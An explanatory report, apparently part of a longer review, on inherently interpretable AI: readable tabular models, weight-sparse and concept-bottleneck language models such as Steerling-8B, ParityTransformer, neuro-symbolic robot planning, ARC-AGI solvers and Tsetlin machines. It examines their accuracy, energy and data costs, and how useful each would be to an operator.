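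Even the readable part can be large. The flower model has 166 concepts and 102 possible answers, which makes 16,932 weights. Classifying a single picture usually requires far fewer. Two concepts were enough to identify a gorilla with more than 90% confidence, while identifying a polar bear with 95% confidence took 14. An operator could check either answer, but learning how the flower model distinguishes flowers in general would take much longer.

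### What a fixed test leaves out

Rudin's objection to fixed data applies to benchmarks, because their scores don't reflect repairs that people make after seeing a model's faults. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of TabArena. They did not let anyone construct better inputs from the data, and they note that doing so could raise accuracy and change the ranking.

Correcting a model's mistake can even lower its score on a fixed test. Suppose again that 5% of the pneumonia patients with asthma died in the hospitals' records because they received intensive care, but that 20% would die with ordinary care. A doctor who corrects the curve for asthma makes the model safer for deciding whom to send home. But the test records come from the same hospitals, so the corrected model predicts 20% where the records show 5%, and its measured accuracy falls.

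How much repairs help in practice is unclear, because the evidence is mainly single cases such as this one and Rudin's manhole model. Experts repairing a model can also remove an effect that is real but surprising. A fair test would give several teams data with a known fault, have some work with readable models and others with opaque ones, and score the results on records from a different hospital.

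Benchmarks also use the inputs as they are, including any errors. COMPAS can require 137 entries for each person, according to Rudin. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%. Accuracy comparisons reflect the effect of such mistakes but don't measure whether a model helps someone find them.

Other flaws in testing can favour readable models. Rudin warns that adding obvious cases to a test inflates the reported accuracy. It also makes differences between models look smaller. If a readable model is right on 70% of difficult cases and an opaque one on 76%, the gap is six points. Adding an equal number of obvious cases that both get right raises the scores to 85% and 88%, a gap of three points. An operator who relies on the system mainly for difficult cases would still face a six-point gap.

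A model labelled "readable" can still be hard to read. An EBM matched the best models in TabArena on a drug-screening dataset, but that dataset has about 1,600 inputs, so the EBM needs about 1,600 curves, more than anyone could keep in mind. People in the apartment experiments did worse with a formula of only eight features. Pair terms make an EBM even harder to read, since the 23 facts in the credit data alone form 253 possible pairs. If two inputs carry much the same information, the model can also divide their effect between two curves almost arbitrarily, so each looks less important than it is. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* ranks its 16 methods by accuracy, not readability, because its researchers found no objective way to compare a set of curves with a tree or a formula.

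Short models can still mislead people who don't know what the inputs mean. A project at Tampere University publishes a three-rule classifier for breast tumours. The project reports that it is 96.4% accurate, compared with 97% for random forests and XGBoost. The first rule classifies a tumour as malignant if "uniformity of cell size" is at least 3.5. In this dataset, doctors graded each feature from 1 to 10, with higher grades further from normal, so the rule picks out cells that vary in size. The project's explanation wrongly describes this as "a highly uniform cell size", although it correctly interprets a high grade for "uniformity of cell shape" as an irregular shape.

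## Language models built to be readable

Large neural networks can write a paragraph or complete a computer program, but a short decision tree or a set of curves can't. Making a model for these tasks readable therefore means changing the network itself. Most language models are *transformers*, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each one. Their layers alternate between *attention*, which copies information from one token to another, and blocks of artificial neurons, which process each token's numbers separately. A final step turns these numbers into a score for every token the model could write next.

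Transformers are hard to read partly because they seem to represent many more features than there are numbers in their internal states. Researchers call this *superposition*. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as quotation marks and dates. Recent designs try to avoid superposition by removing most of the network's connections, adding a layer of named concepts, or restricting what each block of neurons can receive.

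### Removing almost all the connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that OpenAI trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. Training starts with an ordinary network, and after every step the program keeps the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training.

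The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one of them, a piece of text in a program opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. To find the part of the network that does this, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and the channels between layers) that still performed the task well. The search looks for the lowest value of

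error on the task + *λ* × number of nodes kept,

which is the same kind of trade-off as in optimal sparse trees. It freezes every other node at its average value on ordinary code, so that those nodes can't carry information about this particular example. The nodes that remain, with their connections, are the task's *circuit*.

The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and nine connections. It works as follows:

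1. In the first block of neurons, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, attention at the end of the text finds the token that the first neuron marked, and copies the second neuron's value from it.
3. A positive value raises the score for a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

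Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by intervening on the network. With only the circuit active, the model still did the task, and when they disabled the circuit and left everything else running, it did badly. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. (The researchers acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is a weaker test than replacing their values with ones from other examples, which their circuits don't fully pass.)

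Reading a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so reading the simpler model had revealed a fault that opaque models can share, as with the asthma rule.

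In these experiments, setting more weights to zero in a network of a given total size made the circuits smaller and easier to read, but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

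The sparse models, whose weights are mostly zeros, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits that can handle scattered weights. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not close it. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the capability of the leading models.

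Researchers have also suggested using sparse models to study ordinary ones rather than replace them. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model and learned translations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second experiment, on a different task, had a weaker effect. The method could be useful for capable models, but it gives up the main advantage of a readable model. The sparse network becomes a separate explanation of an opaque one, and someone has to test whether that explanation is faithful.

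Reading the circuits is also slow. The team examined three in detail, and each took a researcher about a day. They could only partly read the circuit that tracks whether a variable holds text or a set of items, even though that task is far simpler than advising on a pump.

### Adding a layer of named concepts

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, has a readable last step, but most of the network remains opaque. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. Like an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the model needs training data labelled with concepts, but more than a trillion tokens are too many to label by hand.

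To automate the labelling, the team had a language model with 24 billion parameters write about 500 million descriptive tags for 44 million short passages. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left a library of about 33,700 concepts. The concepts range from broad subjects to details such as a formal tone. A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts to passages and labelled all 11 billion in the training data.

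Steerling-8B uses these labels in a layer just before its final step. The layer splits the list of numbers for each token, *h*, into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *r*.

Here *k* is the sum of the directions for the named concepts that the model considers present, each weighted by its strength, and *u* is a similar sum for about 101,000 concepts that the model found by itself and that had no names during training. The remainder, *r*, is whatever is left. The final step scores each possible token *y* by multiplying these numbers by a fixed list of weights, *w*_*y*, and adding up the results. The score of a sum is the sum of the scores, so

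score of *y* = *k*·*w*_*y* + *u*·*w*_*y* + *r*·*w*_*y*.

The first term splits again into one contribution for each named concept. Suppose the model is advising on the vibrating pump and is about to write "stop". The contributions might be:

| Source | Contribution to the score for "stop" |
|---|---|
| "Machinery faults" | 2.1 |
| "Industrial safety" | 1.4 |
| Other named concepts | 0.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.2 |
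| Remainder | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **6.0** |

An operator could subtract 1.4 to see how much "industrial safety" mattered to the score. But the exact total proves little by itself, because *r* is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts would add up even if the concept directions were random. The important questions are how much of the score comes from named concepts and whether the names are right.

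### How much of the score has a name

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, named and unnamed together, account for about 88% of the score in the base model and 89% after training to follow instructions. In the invented example, the share would be (4.0 + 1.2) / 6.0, or 87%, mostly from named concepts. If named concepts contributed only 0.4 and unnamed ones 4.8, the share would still be 87%, but the operator would understand almost none of it.

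The team also considered removing the remainder, which would have raised the share to 100%, but kept it because models without it were noticeably less capable. This is direct evidence that making a model easier to interpret can reduce its capability.

To check the names, the researchers took 100 concepts and listed the words most characteristic of the passages labelled with each. Nine people saw only these words and tried to name the concept. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and to be incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

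The automatic names therefore describe the labelled passages well, at least in this small sample, but "machinery faults" could still mean something different inside Steerling-8B. To check, the researchers had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept's direction favours most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A concept can also carry information that its name leaves out, as the pump's "worn bearing" score did. Training at first on the correct labels instead of the model's own predictions reduces this leakage but doesn't rule it out.

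A good concept layer should also let people correct the model by strengthening or weakening a concept. Guide Labs tested this by pushing the model towards randomly chosen concepts and having a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for fluency. After the first stage of training, this produced more of the desired concept than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the text was much less fluent (0.97 against 1.59). Further training with these interventions raised the scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for fluency, but the text was still less fluent than the prompted text had been.

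### Whether the cost grows with size

Madsen and colleagues' main claim is that readability carries a small performance penalty that stays the same as models get larger. They trained two kinds of model, each with and without the concept layer. One kind writes from left to right, and the other, like Steerling-8B, fills in blanks a block at a time. They used several amounts of computing power and compared how quickly the prediction error fell.

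| Kind of model | Fall in error with 10 times more computing, without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 13% | 15% |
| Filling in blanks | 11% | 15% |

(The percentages follow from the exponents of the researchers' fitted curves.)

If the concept layer increased error more in larger models, error would fall more slowly with size in models that have the layer, but it fell slightly faster. The researchers don't conclude that concepts make large models better. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up 89% of the smallest model and only about 4% of Steerling-8B. This makes the smallest models with concepts unusually weak, which exaggerates the improvement in larger ones. It could also hide a modest increase in error that grows with model size.

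The tests cover a narrower range than the paper suggests. It describes them as spanning a thousandfold range of computing, but the planned budgets run from 6 × 10^18 to about 3 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between about 10^19 and 10^20 operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10^22, about 250 times the largest budget in the tests, and the scaling comparison includes no model of that size without concepts. The tests are good evidence that the penalty for using concepts doesn't grow rapidly among small models, but they provide little evidence about large ones.

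As the models grew, their concept layers predicted the concept labels more accurately, and the models relied less on the remainder. The tokens most strongly linked to each concept also matched its name better. If this trend continues, a larger model could have a more readable final step, but the network beneath it would be larger and still opaque.

### Whether Steerling-8B saves data

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion chosen to repair weaknesses. The company reports that the model scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This could mean that readable structure helps a model learn from less data. The table compares the base models on seven tests, and again with GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, left out. The last column gives the average on a different set of six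 tests after training to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | Without GSM8K | After instruction training, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

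Steerling-8B scores 51.6, about 11% below the 57.8 average of the six other base models. The instruction-trained version, which is the one an operator would use, scores 26% below the average of the models it was compared with.

Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek across the seven base tests only because of its GSM8K score, which depends heavily on the choice of training text. It scored 14% on GSM8K before the final 150 billion tokens of training, which included 16 billion tokens of mathematics, and 44% afterwards. In a shorter experiment, training on text that was half mathematics also brought the score to 44%, while training on code alone lowered it to 9%. The concept layer was present throughout, so it can't explain these changes.

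Token counts give no better support. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 1.5 times as many as Steerling-8B was trained on, and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, or 11 times as many. Llama 3 is considerably better than Steerling-8B, while Llama 2 is slightly better or worse depending on whether GSM8K is included. Data quality also differs. About 40% of Steerling-8B's first 1.2 trillion tokens were questions and answers that other language models had written from web pages, and newer collections of text are more carefully filtered than those of 2023. To isolate the effect of readability, someone would have to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same text without concepts.

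The token counts also leave out the concept labels, which ordinary models don't receive. Producing the labels probably added little computing. Running a model with 0.6 billion parameters over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 0.6 billion × 1.5 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^21 operations, roughly 2% of what Steerling-8B's training used. Writing the original tags with the larger model would add perhaps another 1% or 2%. These estimates are low because a capable opaque model already existed to write the labels, so part of Steerling-8B's knowledge comes from the data that trained that model.

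### Restricting what each layer can receive

Researchers usually separate the features in an opaque network with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a few active features from a very long list. This explains the network after the fact, and the features may not be ones that the first network uses. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights scored almost as well on automated tests of readability as those trained on networks with learned weights. Some heat maps also failed a similar test with random weights.

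The ParityTransformer has a built-in step before each block of neurons that rewrites a token's numbers as a small set of active features and passes on only those. The block can't use anything else. Attention has no such restriction, because adding one made the features harder to interpret in early experiments.

Storing a list of millions of features at every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each feature's direction from its number in the list. Take feature 5, which is 101 in binary, in a tiny model with four numbers per token. A fixed table selects some of the binary digits for each of the four positions. If the selected digits contain an even number of ones, the position gets a plus sign, and if they contain an odd number, it gets a minus sign. (Whether a count is even or odd is its *parity*, hence the name.)

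| Digits selected | Feature 5 (101) | Feature 6 (110) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | − | + |
| Second and third | − | − |
| First and third | + | − |
| All three | + | + |

The two features have the same sign in two positions and opposite signs in the other two, so they don't overlap and the model can tell them apart. Other pairs in a model this small overlap more. With 2,048 numbers per token, as in the larger ParityTransformer, the method has room for about 4 million features, and no two overlap by more than about 0.045 on a scale where identical features score 1. The model finds the active features quickly by scoring a first level of features, keeping those with the highest scores, and then checking only the features linked to them.

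These directions have no meaning before training. The model learns how to use them, and people or other programs then have to work out what each direction means. Steerling-8B's named concepts, by contrast, have meanings before training starts.

Mack and colleagues trained versions with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, roughly the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They compared these with ordinary models of otherwise identical design that predicted text about equally well.

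| ParityTransformer | Training text needed, compared with an ordinary model | Time per token | Overall training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million parameters, two levels of features | 9.4 times | 1.5 times | 14 times |
| 200 million parameters, three levels | 9.4 times | 2.1 times | 19 times |
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 6.7 times | 1.2 times | 8 times |

The last column is the product of the other two. Mack and colleagues give the overhead as 8 to 14 times at 1.3 billion parameters, but by this calculation the figure of 14 is for the smaller model. The larger model's lower figure may mean that the overhead falls with size, but two model sizes are too few to tell.

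The larger ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens to match what an ordinary model learned from 3 billion, which is strong evidence against the idea that readable structure generally saves data. Requiring that structure removes useful options from the network without adding any information about language.

In return, the ParityTransformer's features gave better control over the model. The researchers tried to change its answers on three well-studied tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, by editing features in one block of neurons. They needed fewer edits than with sparse autoencoders on ordinary models, which suggests that the ParityTransformer's features more faithfully reflect what the model uses. But the features also seem somewhat harder to read, since a language model described them less accurately than it described the autoencoders' features.

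### What an operator could do with them

The designs expose different parts of a model, and their costs are hard to compare because each team measured something different.

| Design | What becomes readable | What stays hard to read | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | The wiring behind a simple task | Complex tasks, whose circuits are larger and less tidy | 100 to 1,000 times more computing |
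| Steerling-8B | How much named concepts add to each token's score | How the network arrived at the concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder | No growing cost among small models |
| ParityTransformer | The features that enter each block of neurons | Attention, and what each feature means | About 8 to 19 times more computing to train |

None of them gives the pump operator an argument she can check. She needs to know which readings suggest a fault, why that fault is likely and why stopping is better than waiting. Steerling-8B could show that the concept "machinery faults" raised the score for the word "stop", but that concept would probably be active in any discussion of a broken pump, including one that ended in advice to keep it running. The concept wouldn't reveal that the model had failed to account for the second delivery line. Steerling-8B can also estimate which words in its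 input influenced the output, which would be more useful if a supervisor's note had led to the recommendation. A reasoning trace at least has the form of an argument, though it may not be the reasoning the model used.

The amount of detail is another problem. Steerling-8B can use up to 160 concepts for each token, so a 200-token recommendation could involve 32,000 contributions. The system adds them up over short passages and ranks them, which makes the list manageable but hides which concept affected which word. Developers investigating a fault have time to look further, but an operator responding to an alarm would need someone to turn the list into a short explanation and then test whether it was faithful.

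All these models are also much less capable than the strongest ones. After instruction training, Steerling-8B solves 49% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 10% of those in a harder test. AISI's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra can solve hard mathematics problems without writing out any working. The ParityTransformers are smaller and weaker than Steerling-8B, and the weight-sparse models only complete Python code. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

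Madsen and colleagues are more optimistic, and believe their results make it feasible to build a readable model at the level of the leading ones. Their best forecast from the small models was a prediction error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual error was 2.72, which is close for such a long extrapolation but somewhat worse than forecast. Forecasting the error of a leading model would require extrapolating much further.

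## Measurements of energy and training data

The ParityTransformer needed several times more training text than an ordinary language model of similar ability. Advocates of neuro-symbolic systems, which combine explicit rules with neural networks, nevertheless expect the rules to save both data and energy. Case and Danger count the psychologist Gary Marcus among the researchers who have long argued for this combination in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. In one of the boldest claims about energy, Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* announces a proof of concept from Matthias Scheutz's robotics laboratory for systems that could use 100 times less energy than current ones and be more accurate.

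### What a fair comparison has to count

A system uses energy when its developers first train it on general data (*pretraining*), when they train it for a particular task, and whenever it attempts that task. Failed attempts use energy too. Write *P* for the pretraining energy, *k* for the number of tasks that share it, *T* for the energy of training on this task, *N* for the number of attempts, *e* for the energy of each attempt and *s* for the share that succeed. Then

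energy per success = (*P*/*k* + *T*) / (*N* × *s*) + *e*/*s*.

The formula leaves out human work. A system may need fewer examples because someone has added information to each one, for instance by labelling it, or has written the rules in advance. Comparisons of training data can therefore be as misleading as comparisons of energy.

### A robot that plans with rules

The Tufts claim rests on an experiment in *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026). A simulated robot arm had to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a tower of blocks from one platform to another, one block at a time, without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. With three blocks, the shortest solution takes seven moves.

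The team compared a neuro-symbolic robot with π0, a *vision-language-action model*. Models of this kind are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The neuro-symbolic robot uses a method that Lorang, Lu and colleagues, in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, describe. It works as follows:

1. The robot receives demonstrations of single moves. A person labels each kind of move and compares pictures to say which arrangements of blocks are the same.
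2. A program joins the moves into a graph, in which each point is an arrangement and each arrow is a move.
3. A solver looks for the simplest set of rules that would produce exactly this graph.
4. Given a starting arrangement and a goal, an ordinary planning program uses the rules to find a sequence of moves.
5. Small neural networks carry out each move. They receive only the positions of the blocks that matter for it, measured from the robot's gripper.

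Duggan and colleagues trained two versions of π0. One received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received a correct plan one step at a time.

| | Neuro-symbolic robot | π0, instruction only | π0, with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training demonstrations | 50 single moves | 300 episodes | 300 episodes |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
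| Single moves completed | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three-block puzzles solved | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block puzzles solved | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

(A megajoule, MJ, is 1,000 kilojoules, kJ, or about 0.28 kilowatt-hours.)

Training the neuro-symbolic robot took about an eightieth of the energy used to train π0. On the three-block puzzle, the neuro-symbolic robot used 0.83 kJ per attempt and succeeded 95% of the time, which works out to about 0.9 kJ per solved puzzle. π0 used 7.96 kJ per attempt and succeeded 34% of the time, or about 23 kJ per solved puzzle. The overall difference in energy use depends on how often the robot does the job.

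| Attempts after training | Neuro-symbolic robot, energy per success | π0, energy per success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 kJ | 225 kJ | 127 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 kJ | 44 kJ | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 kJ | 24 kJ | 27 |

These figures include training for the task but not pretraining. They make the university's "100 times" a fair description of a robot that does the job a thousand times or so, and an exaggeration for one that does it all day for years. Tufts also says that the neuro-symbolic robot needs only 5% of the energy to run, but the paper's figures give about 10% for a three-block attempt and 8% for a single move. (The paper counts no power for a graphics processor, or GPU, in the neuro-symbolic robot, because it doesn't need one. An idle GPU in the same computer would draw about 25 watts and raise an attempt from 0.83 to about 1.9 kJ.)

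### Why the large model failed

It would be natural to conclude that π0 failed because it can't plan. However, Duggan and colleagues found that it mostly failed at gripping and placing blocks. It would miss a block, try again and miss again. Its success on single moves nearly accounts for its score on the whole puzzle. If each of seven moves succeeds 87% of the time, independently of the others, all seven succeed

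0.87⁷ = 0.38

of the time, close to the actual 34%. The same sum gives 93% for the neuro-symbolic robot, which solved 95%. The moves weren't really independent, since π0 tended to fail early or finish the puzzle, but there is little left for bad planning to explain.

The version of π0 that was given a correct plan confirms this, because it had no planning to do and still never solved the puzzle. Its failure surprised Duggan and colleagues, since π0's developers had found that breaking a task into steps helped. They suggest that the varied commands made its movements less precise, while the other version had partly memorised the whole sequence. They had also trained π0 with a default setting meant for a different kind of movement data, but they report that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern. A team that specialised in π0 might still have achieved much better results with it,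 and Duggan and colleagues accept that its performance depends on the data and settings. They expect that large differences in energy and training time would remain even if it succeeded more often.

The rules made a clearer difference in the four-block puzzle, which none of the systems had seen in training. The first block has to go to the middle platform, rather than the right one used for three blocks, but both versions of π0 seemed to carry out the three-block solution even when the plan specified different moves. The neuro-symbolic robot's planner worked out a longer sequence from the same rules.

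A general language model could also supply the plan, but the plan might be invalid. Duggan and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5 pictures of the start and the goal and explained the rules. In 50 tests, it produced the best possible plan 84% of the time and an invalid one the other 16%. Two small open models never produced a valid plan. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may well do better. However, a planning program that has the right rules makes no illegal moves and runs on an ordinary processor.

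### What the savings left out

The 50 demonstrations and the 300 episodes are different kinds of data. Half of π0's episodes were complete three-block solutions, which together contain at least 1,050 moves, so its training set was more than 20 times as large when counted in single moves. However, the neuro-symbolic robot, unlike π0, also received information about which moves lead from one arrangement to another.

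Lorang and colleagues stress that matching pictures takes no knowledge of planning, but their method assumes that the resulting graph is complete and free of errors. Three blocks on three platforms have only 27 legal arrangements, few enough for a person to sort in an afternoon. A factory has far too many for that, and a single wrong match could lead the solver to the wrong rules. They tested the method in six simulated settings, including a kitchen and a forklift that stores pallets, so it isn't limited to one puzzle, but each setting needed its own demonstrations.

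Leaving out pretraining favours π0, because teaching it to control robots had already taken a great deal of energy. But other users share that pretraining and can adapt π0 to jobs unrelated to blocks, so each job's share of the energy may be small if *k* in the formula is large. Duggan and colleagues also used the standard 30,000 training steps, so 68.5 MJ is the energy π0's training used, not the minimum it could have used.

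No operator took part in the experiment, so it provides no evidence about oversight. An operator could read the robot's plan before the arm moved and object to a step, but the plan would not show whether the gripper was going to miss the block, which was the usual problem with π0.

### Learning games from objects

Built-in structure can also reduce the practice that a program needs to learn a game. *AXIOM* (2025) presents a system from the company VERSES that learns simple video games without a neural network. Most game-playing programs start with pixels and have to discover that the screen contains objects. AXIOM assumes objects from the start, and splits the work between four statistical models:

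- One groups pixels into objects by colour and position.
- Another sorts the objects into types, so that what it learns about one ball applies to every ball.
- A third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or moving left, which all objects share.
- The last predicts which motion an object will switch to, given the player's action and the nearest other object.

AXIOM adds a new type or motion when none of the existing ones fits what just happened, and later merges redundant ones. A person can look through the library and see, for instance, that a ball reverses direction when it hits a paddle.

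On ten games, AXIOM outperformed popular deep-learning methods when each had only 10,000 steps of play. But VERSES, which built AXIOM, also designed the games. Their single-coloured shapes move along smooth paths and rarely interact, and AXIOM's design assumes exactly this. The team acknowledges that it has not used AXIOM on the complicated control tasks usual in this field.

An experiment with AXIOM shows how human knowledge can replace data. AXIOM normally learns how close two objects must be before they affect each other. When the researchers set this distance by hand, the score rose in most games, but they had to find the right value for each game. Counting only the steps of play would make this version look more data-efficient, because the count leaves out the work of finding those values.

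### Cheap puzzle solvers, readable and opaque

Small systems have also competed on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule from very few examples. Each puzzle in the first two versions gives two to six examples, each showing a coloured grid before and after the rule is applied. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid.

Case and Danger built AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It repeatedly alters its best candidates and keeps those that improve, scoring each program by its errors plus its complexity, much as algorithms for sparse decision trees do. Built-in pattern-matchers for ideas such as movement and counting guide the search. Anyone who reads code can check the resulting program.

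AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. It uses 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning system of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. The cost per solved puzzle is therefore about $0.0003 for AlexNot and $0.83 for the winning system.

Accuracy has since risen greatly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the private puzzles, which entrants never see. AlexNot's score is for public puzzles, which its designers could study, so the real gap may be wider than the difference between the two scores.

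The extra accuracy takes much more energy, by a rough estimate. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% using four Nvidia L4 GPUs for twelve hours. If it worked through 240 puzzles in that time, it spent 12 GPU-minutes on each. An L4 draws at most 72 watts, so each puzzle took up to 52 kJ, or up to about 59 kJ per puzzle solved. AlexNot would use about 0.3 kJ per puzzle if a processor core draws 10 watts, or about 2.3 kJ per puzzle solved. AlexNot would therefore use about 26 times less energy per solution, but it can't solve most of the puzzles that the larger system solves, however much energy it uses.

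Readability may not be the reason AlexNot needs little energy and training data, because some small networks that nobody can read also need little of both. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million weights. The model starts with a guess at the answer and a list of numbers that holds its intermediate work. It updates the list several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. None of the intermediate steps is in words. The model solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in ARC-AGI-2, more than several language models with over 10,000 times as many weights.

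Mithil Vakde trained another small network from scratch in an hour and a half and reports almost the same scores, 44% and 7%, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2.

| System | Can a person read its reasoning? | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Vakde's network | No | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | No | 8% |
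| AlexNot | Yes | 13.33% |
| AlexNot with the 2025 winner | In part | 31.53% |
| Network with 76 million weights | No | 35.69% |
| Frieder's system | The programs, but not the model that writes them | 87.22% |

(The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.)

AlexNot still seems to use the least energy per puzzle, and it scores higher than the two smallest networks. But one small, completely opaque network that also uses little energy scores well above AlexNot. Each of these systems can do only one kind of puzzle.

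Designers of small, opaque networks can build in knowledge of a test, just as designers of readable systems can. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines how much of the Tiny Recursive Model's success reflects general reasoning. The model has a separate set of learned numbers for each puzzle, and its training uses many altered copies of the examples.

### Logic on small chips

Measurements on small chips are more relevant to a factory that wants a battery-powered sensor on each pump to recognise a failing bearing by itself. A *Tsetlin machine* is one way to build such a sensor. It learns rules such as "vibration is high and pressure is not normal", and each rule votes for or against a fault. Each possible condition in a rule has a counter that goes up or down during training, and the counter's final position determines whether the condition stays in the rule. Checking a rule takes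 only yes-or-no logic, whereas a neural network needs multiplication and addition.

In *ETHEREAL* (2025), Duan, Shafik and Yakovlev ran compressed Tsetlin machines on a small commercial circuit board with eight real datasets. The machines used less than a tenth of the energy of binarised neural networks, whose weights can take only two values. This is a fairly demanding comparison, because binarised networks are also designed to save energy. A specialised chip uses even less energy, classifying an image with 8.6 billionths of a joule, according to *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator* (2025).

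These tests are not independent, because Shafik and Yakovlev have published with Ole-Christoffer Granmo, who invented the method. Measurements by a team with no stake in it are hard to find. People who know a method well will usually run it more efficiently than they run competing methods.

*Low-Energy Reduced RISC-V Instruction Subset Processor for Tsetlin Machine Inference* (2026) shows how much this matters. The researchers simplified a processor and improved the procedure that evaluates a Tsetlin machine's rules, then estimated energy by multiplying power by running time. Power fell by only about 2%, from 0.138 to 0.135 watts, but energy fell by 97% on average because the new version finished much sooner. This thirtyfold saving between two ways of running the same kind of readable model is larger than the tenfold advantage over neural networks that Duan and colleagues report.

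AI systems can also achieve very low power without readable rules. According to the paper on the image chip, neural networks with two- or three-valued weights have achieved good accuracy at very low power on dedicated chips. A Tsetlin machine with thousands of voting rules may be no easier to follow than a large set of curves.

### Large models that feed a planner

Narrow systems such as AlexNot can't recognise an apple in a kitchen or follow an ordinary spoken request. Hybrid systems use a large model for these tasks and explicit rules for planning. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in two simulated households.

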